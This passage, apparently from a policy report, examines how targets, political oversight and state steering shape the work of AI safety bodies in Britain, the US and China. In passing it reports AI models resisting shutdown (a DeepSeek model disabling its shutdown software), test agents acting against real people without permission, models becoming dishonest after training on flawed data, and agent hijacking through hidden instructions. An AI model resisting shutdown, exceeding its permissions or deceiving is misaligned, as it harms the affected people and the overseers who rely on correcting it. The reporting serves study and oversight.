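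The target would also change AISI's relations with companies. A developer could offer only three days of access, or access to an early version that differs from the one it plans to sell. AISI can turn down such an offer or say publicly that it had too little time, but a target would give it a reason to accept and count the model as tested. AISI would also have missed the target in September 2026 because the White House asked companies to withhold new models.

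A target for testing major models before release would depend heavily on definitions, as targets did for ambulance services that decided which emergencies were life-threatening. AISI would want to decide which models count as "major", and might leave out an obscure Chinese model that it couldn't get before release. "Release" is also unclear when a company first gives a model to a few chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. If the target applies only at public release, hundreds of companies might already be using an untested model, but the company may have no finished version to test if the target applies at the first outside use.

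If a body were judged by how many models it tested before release, its work after release would probably suffer most. Users find new ways around a model's safeguards, and developers update their products, so a test from March may be out of date by June. But a second test would add nothing to the count, so it would be the easiest work to postpone when a new model arrived, just as follow-up appointments were at the eye hospital when new patients arrived.

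### Could a body game a target for upkeep or replication?

A funder worried about neglected work might set a target for it, such as ten replications a year. Staff could meet the target by rerunning the same code on the same model, which would catch a typing mistake in the report but not a flaw in the test itself, because the rerun would contain the same flaw. They could also choose small studies that were almost certain to replicate, and avoid the expensive or embarrassing ones that most needed checking.

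A target that counted failed replications would give a team a reason to look for trivial differences and report them as failures. AI models often give different answers to the same question, so a team could find some disagreement with almost any result by setting a strict enough standard.

Staff can also meet software targets without improving the software. A team told to keep fewer than 50 open bug reports could close the hardest ones as "won't fix", or tell users to report several faults together. A target for hours spent on maintenance would tempt staff to record work on new features as maintenance. The share of tests that run without errors is a better target, because it is close to what users want, but engineers could still raise it by deleting the tests that often break, which may well be the difficult ones from which AISI learns most about new models.

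Bevan and Hood propose several ways to limit gaming that could all apply here. They would keep some of the measurement unpredictable, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. They would have independent auditors check the figures. They would also send inspectors in person, because staff who are unhappy about a problem will often tell a visitor what they wouldn't write in a form. They didn't expect any of this to eliminate gaming, and the English government was moving away from visits at the time.

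To make replication unpredictable, an outsider could draw two of last year's reports at random and ask a different team to repeat them. The staff couldn't choose easy cases, and two reports are few enough to repeat properly. Repeating a test wouldn't always be possible, because the company may have since withdrawn the model or AISI may have lost access to it. The original team could keep its code, settings and the model's answers so that the second team could at least recheck the scoring.

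Staff would prepare for such a draw, but they wouldn't know which reports would be chosen. The obvious way to prepare would be to document every test well enough for a stranger to repeat it, which is what the funder wanted.

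## What has political oversight done to the work?

Politicians can change what a public AI safety body does without setting it any targets. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the Trump administration rewrote CAISI's mission, replaced its director and reportedly stopped it from publishing. British ministers changed AISI's name and dropped one of its subjects, but let it keep publishing.

### CAISI from June 2025 to November 2026

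In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replaced "safety" in the American institute's name with "standards and innovation", complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The body's tasks, according to NIST, now include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Its evaluations of national security risks should focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording suits dangers that tests can already reveal, and gives less support to research on problems that may appear only in future systems.

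In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company for his removal. The White House doesn't seem to have given a public reason. Chris Fall, who had worked in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him.

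In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Neither the department nor these people said that the agreements had ended, so CAISI may have lost only the public credit for them.

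President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. This account again came from unnamed people.

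The reported reason was national security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could now carry out cyberattacks, and Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the government to give security more weight when evaluating them. Some officials saw a struggle for control and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In the remarks the newspaper printed, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

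Despite the halt, CAISI published two assessments the following month. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the instruction or approved these two reports individually. In late November, NIST's CAISI page still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment under "News and Updates".

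Even the reports on Chinese models may have stopped covering propaganda. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. The key findings on CAISI's page about GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, covering capabilities and safeguards but not censorship. The omission is odd, because a report on Chinese propaganda would probably have pleased the White House.

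Fall left in July after about three months as director. The Commerce Department confirmed to MeriTalk that he was stepping down, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head. In his letter, Khanna first writes that Fall resigned and later that the White House reportedly "ousted" him. The other accounts describe a resignation without giving his reasons.

Members of Congress began questioning the administration in August. On the 3rd, five Democratic senators asked it to explain how it decided who could use advanced models. The administration had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them, and had reportedly finished but not published a framework for testing new models. In a letter dated 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of CAISI's leaders, the missing announcement and the block on reports.

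The administration has disclosed little since. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. Her complaint concerned the whole department. The national cyber director's office also declined to release key documents on the testing framework around the start of November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

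On 4 October Trump announced a new structure above the existing agencies, a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The other leaders he named came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

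On 8 November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't name. The claim came from two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, and pointed instead to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

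The elections that month may make it easier to find out what happened. Democrats won control of the House, and Lofgren announced that she would seek to chair the science committee. On 12 November she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records, according to press releases from House Science Committee Democrats (2026). So far she has only been able to ask the Commerce Department for documents, but a committee chair can usually subpoena them.

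### Britain's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change.

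Those last two statements are not fully consistent. The institute's founding paper of 2023 listed biased outcomes and discrimination among the harms it would evaluate. In February 2024 the institute described an early study of whether language models gave different career advice to people from different backgrounds. Bias was therefore part of its programme, though probably a small part. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start.

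Much of AISI's later work, including its persuasion study, its sycophancy paper and the Alignment Project, went well beyond security in the ordinary sense. If ministers meant the new name to limit AISI to work on hacking and weapons, they did not enforce that limit.

A list of publications can't show which projects researchers stopped proposing. Someone who studies discrimination may have chosen a university over an institute whose minister had just ruled the subject out. To measure the change properly, an outsider would have to count AISI's projects by subject before and after February 2025, including unpublished ones, and nobody seems to have done this.

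AISI also moved closer to the security services. Transformer reports that Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The institute went on publishing its work under him, so security ties don't have to stop a body from publishing.

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, so the name alone is a poor guide to what happens next. British ministers had good reason to want AISI's results made public, because they used those results to defend the government's record, and Burnham later asked for a private letter to be published. That incentive wouldn't protect a result that embarrassed them. AISI has no legal guarantee that it can publish, and a British minister could give it the same instruction that CAISI reportedly received.

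### What happens when staff can't publish

Published tests can embarrass politicians as well as help them, so politicians may favour only the visible work that helps them and suppress the rest. CAISI's two July reports fit this pattern, since both found that the strongest American models were ahead of a Chinese rival in at least some respects. But two reports are too few to prove it, and one also found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of an American model released only four months earlier.

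The administration also gave CAISI conflicting incentives. In its 2027 budget request, NIST proposed judging the centre by how many reports on frontier models it published. If Congress agreed to that measure and the halt continued, CAISI would miss its only target however well it tested.

A halt on publication could help or harm unglamorous work. It makes reports less rewarding, which should leave more time for repairs and replication, but it also hides mistakes, which makes careful checking less rewarding. The example of the invented body with 100 staff can show which effect is larger. When the funder credited reports in full and unglamorous work at a fraction k of its worth, the body assigned u = k²v staff to unglamorous work, where v is the number on reports. If the funder credits reports at only a fraction j of their worth, this becomes u = (k/j)²v.

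| Situation | Credit for reports (j) | Credit for unglamorous work (k) | Staff on reports | Staff on unglamorous work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are public | 1 | 1/4 | 94 | 6 |
| Halt reduces credit for reports only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 80 | 20 |
| Halt halves both kinds of credit | 1/2 | 1/8 | 94 | 6 |
| Halt hurts unglamorous work more | 1/2 | 1/16 | 98 | 2 |

How the body divides its staff depends only on the ratio of the two kinds of credit, so a halt that made all work less rewarding by the same proportion wouldn't change the division, though staff might work less hard. The harmful case in the last row is plausible for checks on evaluations, because much of the value of those checks to staff comes from avoiding public mistakes. It is less plausible for software maintenance, since a broken program still annoys the people inside CAISI who use it.

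Published test details let outsiders judge how uncertain a result is. In their assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Because the two bodies published the number of attempts, readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, which runs from under 1% to about 45%.

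The staff also disclosed that the network had no active defenders, and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A specialist could use these details to argue that the score was too high or too low. The staff knew this before publishing, so they had reason to check their work. They updated the page on 12 August, nearly three weeks after its release.

CAISI's testing continued inside government, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources in June. In July, two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing models and doing research. Confidential tests have some advantages. A company may give better access if it knows that its competitors won't see the results, and staff can describe a dangerous weakness in full. Intelligence officials may also question a test more carefully than journalists would.

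The results of a secret test have fewer readers than those of a published one, and those readers may all want the same thing. A White House official deciding this week whether to block a model has little use for a replication that arrives in two months. University researchers would value the replication, but they can't ask for it if they don't know the first test took place.

CAISI continued to publish some less visible work. NIST's news list includes a document, issued under CAISI's newest name, on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Like the November draft on measuring uplift, it gives guidance on methods. These documents don't establish that CAISI moved staff from reports to guidance, since it could have published them anyway and still have the same people testing models in private.

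A halt probably harms staff before it harms the software. A confidential assessment won't help a researcher on a short contract get their next job, which would make it even harder to recruit the experts CAISI needs. The Associated Press reports that people have left the centre but doesn't say why. The turnover of directors alone could explain some of the departures, since a new director may cancel a long project that the last one approved.

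Burns's removal may also discourage good candidates. Many of the people who know most about testing advanced models work for the companies that build them. If the White House can dismiss a director because of a former employer, anyone who leaves Anthropic for CAISI would be taking a large risk, and people at other companies might wonder whether theirs will be next. CAISI still has respected staff. According to Transformer, CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment.

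Outsiders also lose a way of judging whether CAISI deserves their trust. If CAISI says nothing about a new American model, the model may have passed its tests, failed them, or never been tested. Companies can publish a public body's findings themselves, but the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. That could mean AISI's tests were better, or that CAISI's findings stayed confidential.

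The companies seem to have kept some confidence in CAISI. In June, OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised its testing as sophisticated. Such praise is weak evidence that the public should trust the centre, because OpenAI may prefer a voluntary tester it knows well to security officials who could delay its products.

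### Should politicians direct these bodies?

A strong argument for letting politicians decide what to do about a dangerous model is that ministers, unlike researchers, answer to voters. When the administration cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, it weighed a security risk against harm to an American company and to allied countries that used the models. Testing can't determine how much each of those matters. An elected government should make that decision, because nobody has given a laboratory the authority to make it alone.

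The argument gives politicians much less reason to control test findings or whether anyone may read them, because voters can't judge how a government handled a risk if they don't know what it knew. In the US, greater White House influence over CAISI came with less democratic oversight, at least for now, as Congress struggled to get answers from the department that houses it.

The need to keep dangerous capabilities secret is a better reason to control publication. A report that explained how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals as well as the engineers who need to fix those safeguards. A body can usually deal with this by leaving out the instructions or waiting until the company has fixed the problem. For example, AISI and CAISI published Kimi K3's success rates without describing how to repeat its attacks.

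A report's conclusion can also be dangerous to publish. The Kimi K3 report revealed that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write programs that exploit software flaws. Anyone would soon be able to download the model, and nobody could then recall it. Officials still let the report be published, which makes it hard to explain the halt by secrecy alone. They may have reasoned that criminals would find the weakness within hours anyway, whereas American companies had given CAISI their unreleased models in confidence. If that was the reason, the administration could have said so without revealing anything dangerous.

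The most practical argument for political direction is that it gives a research body influence, and CAISI's experience partly supports this. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among advisers and business leaders with access to the president. At AISI, by contrast, Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer.

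Some people told the Associated Press that bringing CAISI closer to Trump could make it more prominent and perhaps better funded. This would work if the White House wanted to hear the results. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, backed more resources for CAISI only a month after other officials had reportedly stopped its reports, which shows that some people in the administration value the centre. But closeness to the president also gives its opponents more chances to interfere, and researchers who bring unwelcome results to powerful officials may lose access to them.

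Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that decisions about dangerous models affect the public so much that the government should explain those decisions openly. He also worries that treating model safety mainly as a national security matter will push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

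Private evaluators can't easily replace an independent public body. AI companies have promised to let more of them in, but a company can limit what a private evaluator sees or stop using it. CAISI also depends on voluntary access, so a company could refuse it, but CAISI doesn't need the company's fee to survive. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role remains for government testing if companies set up their own evaluators and hire outside ones. One answer is that somebody has to check the evaluators, and a company has little reason to pay for that slow work.

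Independence also has drawbacks. Researchers have opinions about AI, and many of them used to work for the companies they now test. As head of CAISI, Burns, a former Anthropic employee, would have had to judge the models of Anthropic and its competitors. The White House could reasonably have asked him how he would handle that conflict, and it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. A director from OpenAI or Google would raise the same concern, so it is a weak justification for dismissing Burns in his first week.

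Freedom from politicians also wouldn't by itself produce more replication, which researchers may find as dull as ministers do.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration shows that a government body can publish unwelcome results without being independent of the president. It is part of the Transportation Department, and the president chooses its head. The Associated Press describes how its researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. Buyers expect a rating for a popular new car, so they would notice if one were missing. CAISI's reports had not become routine like this, and Congress did not start asking about the missing reports until August.

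## How does state steering work in China's AI safety research?

In China, laboratories, universities and ministry think tanks, rather than a single national institute, do the work that AISI does. Most of them existed before AI safety became a government concern. Officials steer them with broad plans, standards committees and research money. It is much harder to find out how officials judge the results.

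### A network without its own staff

China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. The foreign institutes had formed an international network without China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), and CnAISDA gave the country a way to take part. Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources, found that CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government but doesn't test models. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English.

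During 2024, several groups apparently competed to become China's AI safety institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. Reports, conferences and foreign contacts would have helped a candidate much more than well-maintained software. Singer and colleagues argue that forming a network instead of a single institute spared the government from choosing a winner. But the members kept their separate identities, so each still has a reason to seek credit under its own name.

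This structure makes CnAISDA's contribution hard to measure. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced an earlier group, the Chinese AI Safety Network, in June 2024. Araujo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website or whether its members would have done them anyway. The same doubt applies to any paper by a CnAISDA member.

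The table covers CnAISDA and four organisations that do the technical work. "Probably" again marks an inference.

| Body | Who funds it | Who appoints its leaders | Does it build models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | No separate budget known | Probably its members, with official approval | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Probably Shanghai's city government for the most part | Probably the city authorities | Yes, the Intern models |
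| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | The science ministry and Beijing's city government | Probably its council, with official approval | Yes, including the Wu Dao models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Probably Beijing's city government | Probably the city authorities | Probably no frontier models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | The industry ministry, and probably fees from companies | Probably the industry ministry | No |

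Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly introduced CnAISDA, wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which department provided it. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. The association's address is at Tsinghua University, and Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so the Party can influence research priorities without giving a laboratory direct orders.

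Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI both build and test models. Their testers can learn from colleagues who train models and study those colleagues' unfinished models without asking a company for access. But the testers also have a reason to avoid embarrassing their employer.

### Plans, committees and careers

The Party's broadest instructions leave researchers a lot of room. In July 2024 its leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety without naming the risks it had in mind, so a laboratory could fit almost any safety project to the instruction. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an official in Jiangsu province later called for research on "frontier safety technology" in a People's Daily article.

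A Politburo study session in April 2025 called more specifically for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Monitoring is continuous, so if officials took this seriously, they would have to pay someone to keep running the tests. The public summary of the session didn't include a budget.

Standards committees turn these themes into documents. The most important is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and new versions in September 2025 and September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, uses these updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding laws. The yearly updates also give researchers a regular opportunity to be seen contributing.

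The laboratories' scientists help to write the state priorities they follow, so influence probably runs in both directions. The Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a standards working group whose vice-chairs come from state bodies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group appears to be part of TC260. Wang Yingchun, also of the laboratory, praised the 2025 framework as a "major leap" on the regulator's website, according to People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

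Committee work can also support less visible tasks. TC260 has proposed eight standards for AI agents and wants to prioritise six of them over the next one or two years, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The standards cover subjects such as security testing and how agents work together. A testing standard is useful only if different laboratories get similar results when they follow it, so someone has to check that they do.

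State bodies don't all have the same priorities. The 2025 framework made preventing loss of control over AI a governing principle. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, gave that risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. These different priorities suggest that the state isn't dictating a single line on AI risk.

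The state also steers research through project calls. University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call from China's national science foundation that promoted the use of AI in scientific discovery, including fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The individual grants were fairly small, but a call can lead many researchers to adapt their proposals to fit it. This call wasn't about safety, so it shows how project calls work but not how much funding safety research receives.

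Career incentives are also changing. In 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to rely less on counts of papers and to stop paying cash rewards for publishing them. This policy should help replication a little, because researchers lose less by writing fewer papers. But it doesn't reward replication, and assessors who read a scientist's best few papers may still prefer new findings.

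It isn't clear how far those rules affect the AI safety bodies. Singer and colleagues' long study of CnAISDA and its members describes their roles and connections, but no targets or performance reviews. Chinese-language budgets and personnel notices might contain more detail. Without them, nobody can say whether the Shanghai laboratory's managers gain more from a published paper, a new standard or a private briefing for officials.

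### What the Shanghai laboratory found

Two reports from the Shanghai laboratory show what this system can produce. The first, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), examined seven risks, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, using a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. No model reached the red zone. All were in the green zone for hacking, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The laboratory helped set the thresholds and also tested the models, so readers need to know the reasons for each threshold before they treat a green result as reassuring.

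*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated five of the seven areas about seven months later. It covered 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones. Its hacking test used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The models solved easy and medium puzzles but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a failed first attempt. Newer models had passed these limits by December 2026, when AISI published its Zero Energy results.

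Another experiment tested a model trained on data that included some flawed examples. Even when only 1% to 5% of the data was flawed, the model became dishonest on other subjects too. Reducing the share of flawed examples made the model only slightly more honest, so a company that cleans up most of its training data may still have much of the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. In the best case, training produced a 62% reduction in how far one model could shift another's opinions, but persuading a model isn't the same as persuading a person. They had less success with agents that build up their own memories and tools, where reminders to behave safely gave only "superficial protection". The laboratory deserves credit for publishing this result, which a body interested only in good news could have left out.

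The second report also contains some unglamorous work. It has a version number and a change log, and it retests most of the first report's risks, although it adds new experiments such as the one on flawed training data. The laboratory also added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, its test of autonomous hacking, for a total of 32. If a model's score differs between the two editions, the change in the test could be the reason, unless the laboratory reran the old scenarios.

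The text introducing the models names Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral among the families tested, but none of them is in the list of 13. The sentence was probably left over from an earlier edition. The mistake is trivial, but a routine check should have caught it. The list also contains none of the laboratory's own Intern models. There may have been a good technical reason, but readers would learn more about the laboratory's independence if it tested its own models by the same rules.

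### Sincere concern or propaganda?

Specialists disagree about how much of China's interest in AI safety is genuine. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) finds growing evidence of concern in research papers, public statements and government documents, but leaves open what China will do about it. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) welcomes dialogue but warns that the Party's goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies. It also argues that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

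Some of this disagreement is about the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and which officials also use for control of political content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required safety assessments aimed mainly at politically sensitive output. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's members test models both for material that could harm China's national image and for help with dangerous chemicals. Anyone counting Chinese "safety evaluations" therefore has to check what each one tested.

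Official speeches don't help decide between the two views, because officials would say the same things with either motive. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes President Xi Jinping as saying in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". He could have said that out of real fear or to reassure other governments. CnAISDA's website is more informative, because it is only in English, which suggests that the association was built mainly for foreigners. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed it largely because it wanted a place in global discussions.

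They find some of the individuals more convincing. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. The conference had an international audience, but it is hard to dismiss his warning as a message only for foreigners. The warning is good evidence that Yao is worried, though it tells us little about the government's views.

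The Shanghai laboratory's reports give some evidence against the propaganda view. Their summaries don't single out American models, which would have been easy if the aim were to embarrass the United States, or any Chinese company. Fangcun AI, which describes itself as an independent Beijing group, criticized a Chinese model more pointedly. It found that a DeepSeek model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Such public assessments are unusual in China, but Fangcun's report is evidence that they are possible.

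The motives of a laboratory's backers also don't determine whether its results are right. British ministers use AISI's tests to defend their own record, but that alone isn't a reason to reject the tests. The Shanghai laboratory's results should likewise be judged by whether another team could repeat its experiments.

### Do papers and conferences crowd out upkeep?

The documented output is mostly papers, frameworks and events. CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Beijing institute, BAAI and CAICT all contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The Shanghai laboratory dated its second risk report 15 February 2026, the day before an international AI summit opened in New Delhi. The timing may be a coincidence, because AI conferences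 are now so frequent that most reports will appear near one.

The Beijing institute's staffing is another reason to expect it to produce papers. Zeng directs the institute, and in February 2026 its researchers published a set of safety tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 21 authors, 20 list an affiliation with the Beijing institute, and 17 of those also list a laboratory in the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute where Zeng is a professor. The new institute therefore seems to share many of its staff with an academic laboratory, and they may have the usual academic preference for creating new tests over maintaining existing ones.

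There is also evidence of continuing work. CAICT ran safety assessments in 2025 and invited companies to register for a new round in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such a programme needs people to update the tests between rounds. Some of the regular monitoring comes from outside the state. Concordia AI, which describes itself as independent of government funding, lists in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter a quarterly report from its risk monitoring platform and a second version of the platform in July 2026.

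The public record probably exaggerates the share of visible work, because repairs seldom make the news and Chinese rules send some important findings to officials first. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The Chinese company Z.ai also removed a public list of software weaknesses that its model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A state laboratory could do a lot of careful checking for officials without any of it appearing in the public record.

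Software records could be better evidence than a count of papers. The Shanghai laboratory runs OpenCompass, an open-source platform for testing language models, whose public code history records each change and its date. A researcher could count the repairs, check whether they slow down when the laboratory is preparing a major report, and compare the pattern with that of AISI's Inspect. OpenCompass mostly measures general ability, so the researcher would learn more about how the laboratory maintains its software than about its safety research.

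## What do AISI and CAISI spend their effort on?

Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes figures on how its staff divide their time. The best public evidence is their lists of publications, a few contracts and the history of their software. These records show a lot of work on testing tools and methods, which gets less attention than a report on a new model. They also show that AISI paid for less upkeep of a widely used set of tests in 2025, although the maintainers had asked it to pay for twice as much.

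### What the two bodies publish

AISI listed 74 blog posts from 4 February 2025 to 26 October 2026. The table sorts them into the five kinds of work by title and summary. It does the same for 13 items about CAISI that NIST listed between January 2025 and early June 2026. Checks on measurement count as testing methods. Alignment research here includes "control", meaning ways to oversee AI systems that may not act as intended.

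| Kind of work | AISI posts | Share of AISI posts | CAISI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models and safeguards | 21 | 28% | 2 |
| Testing tools and methods | 17 | 23% | 3 |
| Alignment research | 9 | 12% | 0 |
| Standards and guidance | 9 | 12% | 4 |
| Grants | 2 | 3% | 0 |
| Partnerships, plans and other news | 16 | 22% | 3 |
| Unclear from the summary | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 100% | 13 |

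Someone else could reasonably sort the posts differently. For example, three of AISI's 21 evaluation posts introduce new benchmarks, and if these counted as tools, posts on tools and methods would outnumber those on evaluations by 20 to 18.

Only five of the 21 evaluation posts are mainly reports on named new models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The others cover trends across many models, attacks on safeguards, or experiments on how chatbots affect people.

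Of the 17 posts on tools and methods, seven introduce software or guides, seven are about how to measure well, such as one on judging whether an automated scorer is reliable, and three are about the security of AISI's own computers. None of the summaries describes a replication of an earlier result. The closest thing to a post about repairs is one from 1 October 2026 on security changes to AISI's testing environment. AISI wrote about this upkeep only after AI agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organisations without permission, an incident it had recently disclosed.

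CAISI's list has more guidance and methods documents than reports on models, even after adding its two model assessments from July 2026 and the two methods documents it issued later. But the reported halt to its publications makes 2026 a poor year for judging what CAISI would have chosen to publish.

### What the count leaves out

Publication lists overstate the share of effort that goes to visible work, because they include only published work. An engineer could make fifty repairs to Inspect without adding to the count, and a short notice about a new partnership adds as much as a year of experiments. The lists are also incomplete records of what the bodies publish. AISI's omits at least one of its posts, an update on a grant programme.

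Both bodies also do work that outsiders never see. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. CAISI leads a taskforce, whose members include the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, that tests models for national security risks. NIST's March overview of its AI work (2026) lists distributing the findings within government as one of the taskforce's goals.

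The same overview mentions benchmarks that CAISI has improved and can share with outside partners, work that a news list easily misses. It also shows how much engineering a single post can involve. To test "agent hijacking", in which hidden instructions trick an AI agent into working for an attacker, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. The public output was a blog post in January 2025 and some improved code.

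AISI gives only a total for its technical staff, with no breakdown by team, so staff lists don't show how it divides its effort. Team labels on its blog posts give a rough idea. Of the 74 posts, 13 are labelled Red Team and six Engineering, but 24 have no label, and engineers may write fewer posts. Job advertisements would show where a body wants to grow, which may differ from where its staff already work. NIST's request for 34 new CAISI positions has the same limitation.

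### A visible product: the test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced but not released to the public. The Star reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first used "capture the flag" puzzles, as the Shanghai laboratory did. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. The puzzles test skills separately, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order.

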